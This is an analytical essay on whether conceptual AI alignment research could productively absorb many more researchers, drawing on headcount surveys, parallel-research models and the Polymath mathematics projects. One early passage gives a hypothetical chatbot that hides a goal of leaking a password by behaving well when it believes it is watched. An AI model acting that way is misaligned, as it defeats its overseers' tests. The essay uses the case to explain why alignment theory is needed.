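# Can conceptual alignment research productively absorb many more researchers?

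## What conceptual alignment research is and what absorbing researchers would mean

AI alignment is research that tries to make artificial intelligence systems do what people intend. Part of the difficulty comes before training, when developers have to turn an intention into something a computer can score. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey meant to draw mathematicians into the field, describes a content recommender that a company builds to benefit its users. If the company doesn't define "benefit" and scores the system by how long people spend on the platform, material that leaves them angry or addicted scores well. People can usually notice and fix a mistake like this in today's systems. Many alignment researchers worry more about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the people who build it, because people might not get the chance to notice or fix its mistakes.

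Alignment research divides roughly into empirical and conceptual work, according to how researchers check whether they are right. Empirical researchers test or train existing AI systems and judge their work by measured results. Conceptual researchers work on the definitions, framings and theory of alignment, and judge their work mainly by argument or proof.

Suppose a laboratory wants to know how often a chatbot disobeys an instruction. Its staff write a thousand conversations in which the chatbot is told to keep a password secret, run the model on all of them, and count the leaks. Forty leaks would be a rate of 4 per cent. After retraining the model, they count again. People can argue about whether the conversations were realistic, but they agree on what counts as a leak.

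Now suppose the staff want to know whether the chatbot has a goal of its own that would lead it to disobey in a situation they never thought to test. They can't settle this by counting until somebody says what it means for a system to have a goal. Levine points out that a thermostat, which seems to pursue a temperature, will chill the room it was built to warm if you wire its output to an air conditioner instead of a heater. The colder the room gets, the more cooling it will call for. An agent that kept succeeding after such a rewiring would need some model of what each mechanism does. This suggests that having a goal in any strong sense also involves having beliefs.

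At least two mathematical accounts describe what the goal itself might be. Economists treat an agent as choosing whatever maximises the expected value of a utility function u, which assigns a number to each possible course of events. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences between gambles satisfy four conditions (roughly, that all gambles are comparable, that preferences never run in a circle, that they do not jump when probabilities shift slightly, and that mixing the same third gamble into both options does not change which is preferred) behaves as if maximising some such function. The other account comes from neuroscience and treats a goal as a probability distribution g over the observations the agent would like to make. The agent acts so that what it observes is unsurprising under g. For example, if an animal's g gives high probability to readings close to its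 normal body temperature, a chill is surprising, and the animal looks for somewhere warm. Setting u equal to the sum of log g(x) over the agent's observations x turns the second account into the first, except for an extra term in the second that rewards the agent for gaining information.

This is a fair example of conceptual progress, in which someone turns a vague question into several precise ones and works out how they are related. Conceptual work can also show what measurement cannot establish. Richens and Everitt, whose theorem Levine presents, proved that in a simplified decision setting, you can reconstruct an agent's causal model of its environment from its choices if you know its utility function and it chooses nearly optimally under a wide range of changes to that environment. If you know neither the goal nor the model, you cannot infer both from behaviour alone, because many pairings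 of a goal with a model produce the same behaviour. For example, a chatbot whose goal is to protect the password may score zero leaks, and so may one whose goal is to leak it but whose model includes someone watching.

That gap is the main reason people want theory. Sequent, a nonprofit research organisation that launched in June 2026, argues that the experimental programmes at AI companies are unlikely to give confidence, *before* a company trains a superintelligent system, that things will go well. The line between the two kinds of work is blurry, though, and Sequent itself plans to do both.

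### The main lines and how many people work on them

Four lines of conceptual research come up throughout the debate about whether the field can grow, and Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) describes all four.

- Agent foundations seeks a mathematical account of agents, goals, beliefs and decisions.
- The Alignment Research Center, a small organisation pursuing an idea of the computer scientist Paul Christiano, tries to explain the workings of a neural network precisely enough to predict its rare, extreme behaviour without having to wait for it.
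- Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda aims at a theory of intelligent agents, human and artificial, in which one could state exactly what it means for two of them to be aligned.
- John Wentworth's work on natural abstractions asks how minds form concepts and when the concepts of one mind translate into those of another, so that people might find their own concepts inside an AI.

Very few people do any of this. Technical AI safety, which includes alignment and related work such as testing models for dangerous abilities, had about 620 full-time equivalents at 68 organisations in September 2025, up from about 300 in 2022. About twelve of these, or 2 per cent, were at organisations devoted mainly to agent foundations or alignment theory: four at the Alignment Research Center, five at Dovetail, two at Kosoy's group and one at Orthogonal. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the oldest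 agent foundations group, would have added ten more, but it switched from research to advocacy in 2024.

Counting organisations misses people who do theory inside larger institutions or on their own, and Wentworth does not appear in that twelve. Arb Research's review counted by line of work instead, with nine entries under theory. Arb puts three people on Kosoy's agenda, five to ten on proofs that a safety procedure would work given unlimited resources, and one to ten on each of six others, including Wentworth's line and the Alignment Research Center's. It gives no figure for agent foundations in general. The other eight entries add up to between 14 and 73 people, with some counted twice, since Wentworth's name appears under two of them. By comparison, Arb guesses that more than 500 people work on what it calls iterative alignment, which means adjusting existing models by training on their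 output.

These counts are rough and inconsistent with each other. If more than 500 people do iterative alignment alone, then 620 cannot be right for the whole of technical safety. The 620 total includes only 40 people at Anthropic and 15 at OpenAI, and it leaves out most Chinese groups. It also lists ten people at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, where a member would have said eighteen. Arb Research spent about two hours on each entry and says its reviewers are specialists in almost none of them. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024* (2024) listed the group now called Dovetail as having one to ten people, and the group's head then wrote in to say that the average over the year had been two.

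The evidence for 2026 is only partial. In June, Nguyen and Barnett (2026) listed everyone they knew of who was working directly on aligning superintelligent systems in *PSA*, a short notice to other safety researchers. Their list was the Alignment Research Center, probably Sequent, parts of Google DeepMind, and some people at universities or working independently. A commenter replied that a few hundred people do direct alignment work. Most of that disagreement is about definitions, because the commenter included research on supervising, understanding and stress-testing current models, which is largely empirical. Sequent adds less to the total than its launch might suggest, because it combines two existing groups, the alignment team of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Timaeus, a research nonprofit (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 461*). The evidence supports only a rough estimate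 of several dozen people, perhaps a hundred, doing conceptual research in the narrower sense.

Another commenter on Nguyen and Barnett thought that theoretical alignment was in a slump because it is hard to see where it fits. Five years earlier, many people had assumed that building a generally intelligent machine would require a theory of intelligence, and that the same theory would show how to steer it. Companies then got most of the way to such a machine with data, computing power and trial and error, and on this view alignment will probably be achieved the same way. Someone replied by asking how trial and error could work on a system that has already escaped control. Anyone who finds this objection weak will see little value in adding theorists, even if the field could use them well.

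### What counts as absorbing a researcher

A field absorbs researchers productively if each new one still raises its chance of success, or speeds up its progress, by enough to justify the cost. The average achievement of existing researchers is a poor guide to the effect of adding one more, and so is the number of posts that employers fill.

New posts for conceptual alignment researchers would be easy to fill. AI safety research fellowships expect to graduate between 2,000 and 2,500 people in 2026, and many accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants. A funder could probably increase the number of paid conceptual researchers fivefold within a year or two. That would show that the funder had money and that people wanted the jobs, but it would be weak evidence that the research had sped up.

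Each new researcher also needs experienced researchers' time, as well as a salary. In empirical work a newcomer can run an experiment and learn from the result, but in conceptual work someone experienced usually has to read the draft and judge whether it has any merit. Such readers are scarce. Conjecture, an AI company, complained in *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022), its plan for a programme to train new conceptual researchers, that even established researchers got little feedback from the field's main forum and that newcomers got almost none. If ten experienced researchers each spend half a day a week reading newcomers' work, the field gives up the equivalent of one full-time experienced researcher, so it gains only if the newcomers contribute more than that researcher would have.

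The benefits may be very uneven. If forty-nine out of fifty new researchers contribute nothing and the fiftieth finds the right definition of a goal, hiring all fifty may have been an excellent decision, but a survey of what the typical recruit achieved would not show this. The benefits also depend on timing. Sequent thinks superintelligence may arrive within the next few years, and if so, a theory that takes twenty years is worth much less than one that is ready in time to be used.

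"Adding people" can mean three different things, and a field might be good at one of them and hopeless at the others.

The most familiar way to absorb researchers is to have more people work on one problem. Levine ends each section of the survey with an open problem that a working mathematician could take up without any background in AI safety. One of them concerns two programs that read each other's source code, each of which cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. A theorem of mathematical logic shows that two such programs do cooperate if they can search through proofs of any length. Real programs have to stop searching at some point, and the open problem is how long a search they need. One person could write the programs and tabulate the shortest search that works in small cases while someone else tries to prove a general bound. More people help to the extent that the problem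 can be divided this way, and someone had to state it precisely first.

The field can also grow by adding independent research directions. A research direction is a distinct approach to alignment, with its own starting intuition and questions. Adding one doesn't speed up the existing directions, but it adds another chance that somebody is on the right track. Conjecture argued that no current approach looked like a full solution, so the field needed many more people working on the problem from different angles. It worried that the usual remedy, mentoring by established researchers, taught newcomers to see the problem as their mentors did. This kind of growth depends on a supply of direction-setters, people who can start and lead their own direction.

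Finally, a funder can give existing leaders more support, such as close collaborators, managers, engineers and administrators. Wentworth has developed much of the recent work on natural abstractions with David Lorell, and Kosoy has a similar partnership with Alexander Appel. Nobody in these arrangements has to invent a new direction, but a single thinker can presumably use only so many assistants, and their help is only as valuable as the leader's idea. Sequent is partly betting on this kind of growth. It wants to gather "the small number of people best placed to do this work" in one building, where they will talk regularly.

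The arguments about which of these to fund rest on two opposed expectations. One is that progress depends on rare insight. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute holds a version of this view, arguing that skilled alignment researchers do not "stack", because each pursues their own research direction instead of speeding up someone else's. If that is right, a much larger field would consist mostly of people waiting for an idea or working on problems that do not matter.

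The other expectation is that the field is simply small and young. Only a handful of people worked full-time on AI safety in the early 2010s, and only dozens do conceptual work now, whereas established sciences have often had thousands of people work on a hard problem for decades before solving it. Conjecture added that, historically, answers in confusing subjects have tended to come from fragments contributed by many people with different approaches, and seldom from one genius.

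Both views predict slow progress in a field of this size, so the slow progress so far doesn't help us choose between them. They differ only on what would happen if the number of researchers grew a great deal. Conceptual alignment research has never been large enough to test this, so much of the usable evidence comes from mathematics and physics.

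## How the time to a result depends on the number of researchers

Soares argued in two posts on online alignment research forums that more people would help very little. In 2022 he argued that part of the research takes decades however many people do it, and in 2023 he added that skilled researchers do not "stack". Both posts rest on small invented examples rather than data, and many of the replies in effect offer a different example, so it helps to work through the arithmetic.

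### Research that takes decades at any headcount

In 2022, Soares responded to AI researchers who justified speeding up AI on the grounds that their work advanced alignment even more. He supposed that alignment needs 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be divided into pieces that take one person five years each, and people can work on all of them in parallel. The other 100 consist of four pieces that take 25 years each, however many people help.

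Forty people could finish all of this in 25 years. Four would work on the long pieces the whole time, while the other 36 did five of the 180 short ones each. Twenty people would need 50 years, so adding people helps a great deal until there are forty. Beyond that, extra people save no time. A staff of 400 would finish the short pieces in five years, but the long ones would still take 25.

Suppose that AI too powerful to control is 26 years away. The long pieces take 25 years, so the field has a year to spare. If research brings the date forward by two years, the field has only 24 years and fails, even if that same research completes all 900 years' worth of short pieces and the field hires another million people.

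Computer scientists call this reasoning Amdahl's law. Duraisamy (2025) applies it to science in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*. If you speed up a fraction f of the work by a factor of S, the whole goes 1/(1 − f + f/S) times as fast. Making 40 per cent of the work 90 times faster makes the whole only about 65 per cent faster, because the other 60 per cent takes as long as before. In Soares's example, f is 0.9. If the four long pieces had to be done one after another, no number of people could work more than ten times as fast as one person. Since four people can work on them at the same time, the limit is forty times.

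The time to a result then depends on whether any piece of alignment research takes 25 years. Soares thinks that studying the behaviour of existing systems divides well, since many people can make observations at the same time. He expects the long pieces to be in conceptual research, where progress requires the right concepts for thinking about minds and goals. In his reading, mathematical analysis and quantum physics each grew up around slightly wrong concepts, and replacing them took a new generation that had enough training to see the problem and was young enough to look at the subject afresh. He adds that work like Einstein's on gravity or Grothendieck's on algebraic geometry seems to need one person thinking for years. If alignment has to go through several such generations, it will probably take longer than 25 years.

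A commenter pointed out that all these examples came from mathematics and theory, and that engineering moves much faster when a country at war assigns many more people to it. The reply was that nobody yet knows how to align a superintelligent system even in principle, so engineers have nothing to build, but that the field could use an enormous number of them once somebody works out how. I think this exchange narrows the disagreement, because both sides expect that the field will suddenly be able to use many more people when a vague question becomes precise. They differ on how much of alignment has reached that point.

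Researchers also can't easily tell in advance which pieces will take longest. A second commenter argued that putting serial work first assumes somebody already knows how to allocate researchers, when that knowledge may itself come from work that many people can do at once. For example, twenty people could each spend a year on a different approach, and the field would know more about where the 25-year pieces were.

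### Leaders who strike out on their own

In the 2023 post, Soares says that researchers stack if quadrupling a team of highly skilled people lets it finish in about a quarter of the time. He doesn't think alignment researchers do, because anyone who arrives with the vision to lead starts their own research direction. Paul Christiano's work did not speed up that of Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. John Wentworth's work did not speed up either of theirs, and Vanessa Kosoy's does not overlap with any of the three. Soares had tried several times to get more than one such person to lead research in the same direction, and failed.

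Soares's explanation is that the range of possible approaches is huge and most people can't make progress without an intuition to guide them. Intuitions that might lead to a solution are rare, so two people with such intuitions will probably have different ones. He guesses that a like-minded collaborator and good administrative support might still double a leader's speed.

Soares then imagines that every leader's direction would eventually succeed, but only after 30 years. In that case, a hundred leaders would finish no sooner than one. Doubling a single leader's speed would cut the time to 15 years, so in this example hiring assistants would help more than finding more leaders. He grants that real directions take different amounts of time and that adding new ones shortens the expected time at least a little.

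The evidence for this is a handful of careers and Soares's failed attempts. Some people who replied accepted the pattern but blamed something other than the nature of the problem. One said that alignment researchers would rather invent their own formalism than learn somebody else's, and that their forums reward them for it, whereas a university researcher who ignored earlier work would struggle to publish. Another said that getting talented people to work together is a separate skill, that professional managers regularly fail at it, and that a few failures by a researcher are weak evidence.

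The field may also have been too small for good partnerships to form. A commenter with experience of academic research estimated that two competent researchers have between a 1 in 200 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of seeing a new problem in the same way and getting on well enough to make each other more productive. Ten researchers form 45 pairs, so at those odds you would expect none. A hundred researchers form 4,950 pairs, which would give about 5 to 25 good partnerships. The odds are only one person's impression, and the partners would still have to find each other. But if the odds are roughly right, Soares's description of the field he saw may not hold for one ten times the size, even if it was accurate.

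### The first direction to finish

Several people objected that directions would not all take exactly 30 years. One suggested treating the finishing time as random, with an exponential distribution, so that a direction has the same chance of succeeding in any given year, about 1 in 30, no matter how long it has been going. With n directions there are n such chances every year, so the first success comes after 30/n years on average. Ten directions would take three years on average, the same as if all ten leaders had worked on one project and their work had stacked perfectly.

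This is implausibly optimistic, since with a hundred directions the average wait would be under four months. An exponential distribution allows a direction to succeed on its first day, before anyone has learned the subject. Woods and Ace made a similar assumption on the Effective Altruism Forum when they hoped that one of the new researchers might be only a year away from the crucial insight.

Computer scientists have studied this kind of race because one way to use many processors is to start the same randomised search on each and stop when the first one finishes. Truchet, Richoux and Codognet (2012), in *Prediction of Parallel Speed-ups for Las Vegas Algorithms*, showed how to use running times on a single processor to predict the speed-up from using many. If F(x) is the chance that one run has finished by time x, the chance that at least one of n independent runs has finished is 1 − (1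 − F(x))ⁿ. Suppose each run takes a minimum time m plus an exponentially distributed wait that averages s. Then the first of n runs finishes after m + s/n on average. Their predictions matched a real program very well up to 100 processors and were out by about 20 per cent at 256.

If each research direction takes at least ten years and the average stays at 30, the first of n directions finishes after 10 + 20/n years on average. The table compares this assumption with the other two. All the inputs are invented.

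| Time each direction takes | Average wait with 1 direction | With 10 | With 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 30 years | 30 years | 30 years | 30 years |
| Any length, 30 years on average | 30 years | 3 years | 0.3 years |
| At least 10 years, 30 years on average | 30 years | 12 years | 10.2 years |

With a minimum time, the first ten directions bring nearly all the benefit and the next ninety save less than two years. Planners of military research have faced the same limit. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) describes an example that the economist Richard Nelson worked out in 1961, in which an air force wants a new fighter. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. It has a 40 per cent chance of being a good design, which takes another 20 months and $50 million to complete. A poor design takes another 50 months and $100 million. Building one prototype leads to a fighter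 in 58 months on average, at an average cost of $90 million. Building two at once cuts the averages to 50.8 months and $88 million, because the air force is less likely to be stuck with a poor design. However many prototypes it builds, it can't have a fighter in under 40 months.

Scherer points out that Nelson left out a cheaper option: building one prototype, then another only if the last one is poor. Allowing up to three attempts costs $80.4 million on average but takes 65.7 months. Making attempts one after another is cheaper but slower than making them at the same time, so a funder who expects superintelligence within a few years would presumably prefer simultaneous attempts.

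The average wait can be misleading if there is a deadline. In the ten-year-minimum model, the chance that at least one of n directions finishes within D years is 1 − e^(−n(D − 10)/20) if D is more than ten. If the deadline is 11 years away, ten directions have a 39 per cent chance of meeting it and a hundred have a 99 per cent chance, even though the average waits differ by less than two years. If the deadline is nine years away, the chance is zero in both cases. So a large field may be worth a great deal if the deadline falls just after the minimum time but almost nothing if it falls just before, and nobody knows the deadline or the minimum time to within a year.

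The minimum time also starts over for each new direction. If a direction needs at least ten years, one founded in 2027 can't succeed before 2037, whereas Kosoy's and Wentworth's have already completed some of those years. This is a reason to support existing directions if the deadline is short.

### The chance that any direction works

The discussion so far has assumed that every research direction eventually succeeds. It seems more likely that most lead nowhere and that nobody can tell which ones will until somebody tries them, as one of the replies to Soares argued. If so, adding researchers raises the chance of finding an answer at all, regardless of how it affects the timing.

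Suppose each research direction has a 2 per cent chance of working, independently of the others. The chance that fifty directions all fail is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36 per cent, so the chance that at least one works is 64 per cent. With two hundred directions, it is 98 per cent. A funder who believed this should pay for as many directions as possible.

Suppose instead that there is a 50 per cent chance that no direction anybody can see today can work, and that otherwise each has a 4 per cent chance of working. Any single direction still has a 2 per cent chance, so the two situations look identical to somebody assessing one grant application. But fifty directions now give a 43.5 per cent chance of success, and two hundred give just under 50. The extra 150 directions therefore add less than 7 percentage points, compared with 34 in the previous case.

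Soares suggests that the directions that work may be visible only to people who grew up with the partial successes and failures of an earlier generation. If so, more first-generation researchers would mostly mean more people who can't see the answer. A more hopeful reply argued that early researchers map the subject even when they disagree about everything, so somebody who arrives later can read in a few weeks why the obvious approaches fail, and start closer to the solution. Adding people now would then shorten the next generation's work, though that generation would still have to wait for them to publish.

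During the Second World War the US government was in something closer to the first situation. Scherer recounts that it initially supported five ways of producing material for an atomic bomb, at an expected cost of about $100 million each. In December 1941 its advisers thought centrifuges were one of the two most promising methods, but by November 1942 it had cancelled the centrifuge plant. The methods relied on different physical processes, so the trouble with centrifuges didn't affect the others.

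It's not obvious that alignment directions differ in this way. Scherer warns that an organisation running several projects at once may favour the same broad approach in all of them, which reduces the value of each additional one. Conjecture has the same concern about mentors who teach newcomers to see the problem as they do. If fifty directions all assume, for example, that an advanced AI will have something like a utility function, and it won't, then funding all fifty gives no more protection than funding one.

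### The best of many attempts

Some research results matter far more than others, so they can't be sorted simply into successes and failures. One of the AI researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) described research ideas as having a long tail, in which most are mediocre and a minority are very important. When this is true, the best idea in the field is what counts.

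How much extra researchers improve the best idea depends on the tail of the distribution of idea quality. Human height has a thin tail, so the tallest of 400 men would probably be only about three centimetres taller than the tallest of 100. The standard example of a heavy tail is the Pareto distribution, in which the share of attempts worth more than x is x^(−α). A smaller α means a heavier tail. The best of n attempts will be worth roughly the amount that one attempt in n exceeds, so x^(−α) = 1/n, which gives x = n^(1/α). Four times as many attempts therefore make the best one twice as good if α is 2, and four times as good if α is 1. A commenter on Soares's post simulated a heavy-tailed case and found that the best result grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, but agreed with Soares that each attempt might still need a minimum time.

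No one has measured α for conceptual alignment. Scherer reports that the most profitable tenth of innovations accounts for 48 to 93 per cent of profits in the samples economists have studied. If profits followed a Pareto distribution, α would be between about 1.0 and 1.5, and four times as many attempts would make the best one 2.6 to 3.8 times as good. That estimate is probably too high, because Scherer finds that a lognormal distribution usually fits the data better, and its tail eventually becomes thinner than a Pareto tail. Profit is also a poor measure of how good a theory is.

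Someone also has to recognise the best idea. Two people in the same interviews thought that AI systems would easily produce large numbers of ideas and that the difficulty would be telling the good ones from the bad. Experienced readers are already scarce in conceptual alignment, and four hundred proposals may be worth little more than a hundred if there are only enough readers for a hundred.

The formula also assumes that newcomers are as likely to have a great idea as the people already in the field, which is false if the ablest people joined first. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, estimate that the average ability of American researchers fell by 49 per cent between 1960 and 2017, while the share of the workforce in research tripled. They infer ability from earnings. For example, people who leave research had been earning less than those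 who stay, which suggests that researchers who are close to choosing another career are less able than the average. They also cite a Danish study in which the average IQ of doctoral students fell substantially as Denmark expanded its doctoral programmes under a policy begun in 2002.

Even on these figures, growth was worthwhile, because tripling the number of researchers while halving their average ability still raises total ability by half. But total ability is the wrong measure if the result depends on one exceptional person who has already joined the field.

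I doubt that conceptual alignment has already attracted the ablest people. To join first, they would have needed to hear of it and be able to make a living from it, and for most of its history neither was likely. One commenter on Soares's post estimated that about 200,000 people worldwide are four standard deviations above average in ability, compared with about 300 then working on AI safety. Ekerdt and Wu's result also comes mainly from the growth of college education. Researchers made up a falling share of graduates over the period, which slightly raised their average ability. Still, people who have thought about alignment for years without pay may be unusually suited to it in ways that an IQ test wouldn't detect, and a funder who hires from outside the field would not be selecting for that.

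### Duplicated work and the limits of dividing it

Economists use a single number, λ (lambda), to summarise how much effort is wasted when people do the same work at the same time. The usual example is a patent race, in which several companies pay for the same invention. In growth models that follow the work of Charles Jones, the rate of technological progress depends on the number of researchers raised to the power λ, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls the "stepping-on-toes parameter". If λ is 1, four times as many researchers do four times as much effective research. If λ is 0.5, they do only twice as much, and doing four times as much takes sixteen times as many researchers.

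Researchers duplicate each other's work even if nobody is racing. Scherer simulated research as throwing darts at a board with 100 cells, where a second hit on a cell adds nothing. When 100 darts land at random, they hit about 63 cells, and the remaining darts are wasted. Doubling the number of darts to 200 raises the number of cells hit to only about 87, which is slightly worse than λ = 0.5 would predict. But going from 10 darts to 20 nearly doubles the number of cells hit. In this example, λ is close to 1 while the board is mostly empty and falls as the board fills up.

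That is encouraging for a field of a few dozen people, so long as they spread out. A commenter replying to Soares suggested a rough test: a field is crowded when even very productive researchers keep discovering that somebody has already looked at their idea. The commenter worked in another field where this was common, and guessed that alignment was still far from crowded.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a λ of 0.75 for the economy as a whole. At that value, four times as many researchers get 2.8 times as much done, and a hundred times as many get about 32 times as much done. The evidence for any particular value is thin. Over the past century, the number of researchers has grown enormously without a matching acceleration in progress. This could be because they duplicated each other's work or because the remaining ideas were harder to find. Another possible reason,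 based on Ekerdt and Wu's work, is that the researchers were less able on average. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods, notes that an influential study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which concluded that ideas are getting harder to find, had to assume a value for λ that its data could not support.

A deeper problem with using λ to predict the effect of very large growth in a field is that any λ above zero implies that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. At λ = 0.5, ten thousand times as many researchers would finish a 30-year job in under four months. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Trammell (2026) objects that this can't be right. However many engineers a robot factory hires, they won't double its productivity in the next ten minutes,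 because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

Trammell proposes that effective research is limited by whichever is scarcer, the researchers and their equipment or what he calls "parallelization technology", which is whatever lets people divide the work, coordinate it and combine the results. In the factory, this might be a simulation of the production line accurate enough for engineers to test many changes at once. Until they have one, adding engineers beyond a certain number doesn't help. In conceptual alignment, a precisely stated problem could serve the same purpose, because it lets two people who have never met work on different halves of it. Researchers can therefore raise the limit on how many people can usefully contribute, although doing so also takes research and time.

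Trammell would like to measure the ceiling by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined task, such as making a small language model train more efficiently, and seeing how far each group gets in a fixed period. The longer technical paper behind the report also suggests studying past improvements on such a task to see which depended on earlier ones and which people could have discovered in any order. Neither test would transfer easily to conceptual alignment, where there is no training time to measure and people disagree about what counts as an improvement. The nearest substitute is probably to study how older theoretical subjects developed.

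Trammell thinks that a lack of researchers has usually held technology back more than the difficulty of dividing their work, which is fairly encouraging for people who want the field to grow. But his example of where extra researchers might disappoint is worrying for alignment. He suggests that a hundred copies of Einstein might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than Einstein and Niels Bohr did, because the copies would all have had the same biases.

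Whether conceptual alignment could use many more researchers therefore depends mostly on the minimum time a research direction needs, how much the directions share the same mistakes, and how good the next entrants are compared with current researchers. If a direction can succeed in three years, the directions fail for different reasons, and many able people have never heard of the field, then the field could probably absorb several times its present numbers. If a direction needs at least 25 years, new ones can't help meet an earlier deadline, however talented the people who start them.

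## The Polymath projects, open collaboration on a single problem

Mathematicians have tested whether a large group can speed up work on one hard problem. In January 2009 Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician who had won the Fields Medal, asked on his blog whether "massively collaborative mathematics" was possible. Large groups had already finished work that splits into a vast number of separate tasks. According to Scientific American's *Project Polymath* (2010), Gowers was asking whether blog readers could post comments to solve a problem that doesn't split up naturally.

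He had two reasons for optimism. First, mathematicians lose weeks or months on approaches that fail, and early criticism should save time because an approach that looks promising to one expert often looks hopeless to another. Second, as Browne reports in *A puzzle went unsolved for 80 years*, nobody needs to worry that a rival will publish first if everyone works in the open, because the blog shows where each idea came from.

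Gowers drafted twelve rules and expanded them to fifteen after readers commented, as Barany (2010) describes in *[B]ut this is blog maths and we're free to make up conventions*. Each comment was to be short and contain a single idea, even a half-formed one. Participants were to put off technical work until they clearly needed it, and not to post anything that required them to go away and calculate on paper, because Gowers wanted everybody's thinking on display. In a passage quoted in *Massively Collaborative Mathematics*, he wrote that the group would ideally solve the problem "with no single individual having to think all that hard".

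### Six weeks on one theorem

For the first project, Polymath1, Gowers chose the density Hales–Jewett theorem, which concerns strings of n symbols, each of them 1, 2 or 3. Replacing every x in a template such as 1x3x by 1, then by 2, then by 3 produces three strings, 1131, 1232 and 1333, which together are called a combinatorial line. According to the theorem, any selection containing a fixed share of all the strings, however small, must include a combinatorial line once n is large enough.

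Mathematicians had known since 1991 that this was true, but the existing proof used difficult tools from another branch of mathematics. Gowers wanted a proof by elementary counting arguments for an important special case, or an explanation of why the approach he suggested would fail. He put the chance of success at "substantially less than 100%". Six weeks later he announced that the group had probably solved the problem. Its proof covered the full theorem and used a different approach from the one he had proposed. Writing up the proof took about six months.

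In all, 39 people wrote 1,228 comments, but six professional mathematicians did most of the work. In the first week, Nielsen, a physicist who set up the project's wiki, saw nearly 300 substantive comments and about 14 people making mathematical contributions. He reported in *The Polymath project* (2009) that after seven weeks the project's timeline listed 23 people as having made notable contributions. Gowers had expected dozens of contributors, but remarked that the number settled down to "a handful, all of whom I knew personally".

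Outsiders did sometimes help. *How to build the global mathematics brain* (Aron, 2011) describes Jason Dyer, a schoolteacher in Arizona who couldn't follow all the advanced arguments. Dyer worked on a puzzle about removing coins from a triangular grid until no smaller triangles were left. The puzzle wasn't related to the theorem in the way people had suspected, but exploring it led Dyer to something useful for the proof.

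Nielsen pointed out that Wikipedia and Linux also had few serious contributors in their first weeks, and he believed that later Polymath projects could grow much larger. The number of active participants didn't grow, however. Four years later, Polymath8 attracted far more attention but had only a dozen or two.

### From 70,000,000 to 246

Polymath8 began with Yitang Zhang's proof, in May 2013, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 70,000,000. No one had previously proved this for any finite bound without assuming an unproved conjecture. Zhang had published little in the area for over a decade. He had worked in isolation for years, according to ThatsMaths' *Massive collaboration in maths* (2019), though his proof combined and modified methods published by several other mathematicians.

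The project's participants later wrote a detailed retrospective, *The "Bounded Gaps Between Primes" Polymath Project* (Polymath, 2014). Its account of how Zhang arrived at 70,000,000 also explains why so many people could help to lower it. Adding 5 to each number in the pattern (0, 2, 6) gives 5, 7 and 11, which are all prime, and adding 11 gives 11, 13 and 17, which are also prime. The pattern (0, 2, 4) doesn't work, because one of any three numbers spaced like this is a multiple of 3. A pattern is called admissible if no prime rules it out in this way.

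Zhang showed that if an admissible pattern has enough numbers, you can shift it to infinitely many places where it contains at least two primes. Those two primes can't be further apart than the width of the pattern. Zhang needed k = 3,500,000 numbers, and his pattern was less than 70,000,000 wide. Anyone who found a narrower pattern with as many numbers, or showed that a smaller k was enough, would lower the bound. If k could be brought down to 3, the pattern (0, 2, 6) would give a bound of 6.

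The first improvements came from individuals. Within about two weeks, Mark Lewko had lowered the bound to 63,374,611 by replacing one crude estimate, and Tim Trudgian and Scott Morrison had made other small changes that lowered it to 59,874,594 and 59,470,640. Other mathematicians then began posting improvements in the comments on Morrison's blog post. Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, meant to spend a few minutes on the problem and ended up running it as a Polymath project for most of a year.

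By the middle of June the participants had split Zhang's argument into five linked parts. The argument relies on an estimate of how evenly the primes are spread among the possible remainders when divided by large numbers, and the errors in this estimate come in three types. One group worked on reducing the first two types, and another on reducing the third. A third group combined the results into a single estimate, a fourth turned that estimate into a value of k, and a fifth looked for the narrowest admissible pattern of k numbers. Tao compared this to a production line, in which an improvement in one of the error estimates passed from group to group and soon led to a new bound. The values improved daily for several weeks.

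Experts who had not been participating made some of the largest improvements. Janos Pintz went through Zhang's whole paper alone and released a preprint that, once the group had corrected its arithmetic, lowered the bound to about 280,000. When k had fallen to around 6,000, an error term that had been too small to matter began to limit progress, and Pintz found a way around it that cut k to about 5,000. Four other number theorists contributed a simpler and stronger treatment of the third type of error term. One of them, Philippe Michel, wrote that without the project they would probably never have published such a technical improvement and would have forgotten about it. After three months, k was 632 and the bound was 4,680.

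The group was finishing its paper in October when James Maynard, who had been a graduate student working on closely related problems, announced a bound of 700 and quickly revised it to 600. Maynard had been revisiting an idea from several months earlier about the sieve, the part of the argument that turns information about the spread of primes into a value of k. The new sieve worked so well that it didn't need the estimates on which Zhang and the group had spent most of their effort. It also gave the first proof that clusters of any given number of primes occur infinitely often within a bounded distance. Tao had independently begun to reach similar conclusions, with less precise numbers.

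Maynard then joined the group for a second phase. The group lowered the bound from 600 to 300 by making his code faster and running it on more powerful machines, and improvements to the sieve helped lower it to 246. The group also tried to find out how low the bound could go assuming a strong conjecture about how evenly primes are spread. Maynard had reached 12 under a similar assumption. To do better, they had to get a measure of the sieve's efficiency above 2, and over several weeks they raised it from 1.845 to 1.937 and then to 1.951. A trick that slightly enlarged the range of sieves they could use then raised it to 2.018. This lowered the conditional bound to 8, and a similar effort later lowered it to 6, which is the limit for any method of this kind.

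| Bound | Who reached it | What made it possible |
|---|---|---|
| 70,000,000 | Zhang, alone | The first proof of any finite bound |
| 59,470,640 | Lewko, Trudgian and Morrison, separately | Small changes to Zhang's choices |
| 4,680 | The group, with arguments brought in by outside experts | Three months of work on all five parts |
| 600 | Maynard, alone | A new kind of sieve |
| 246 | The group, with Maynard | Better versions of Maynard's sieve and more computing power |

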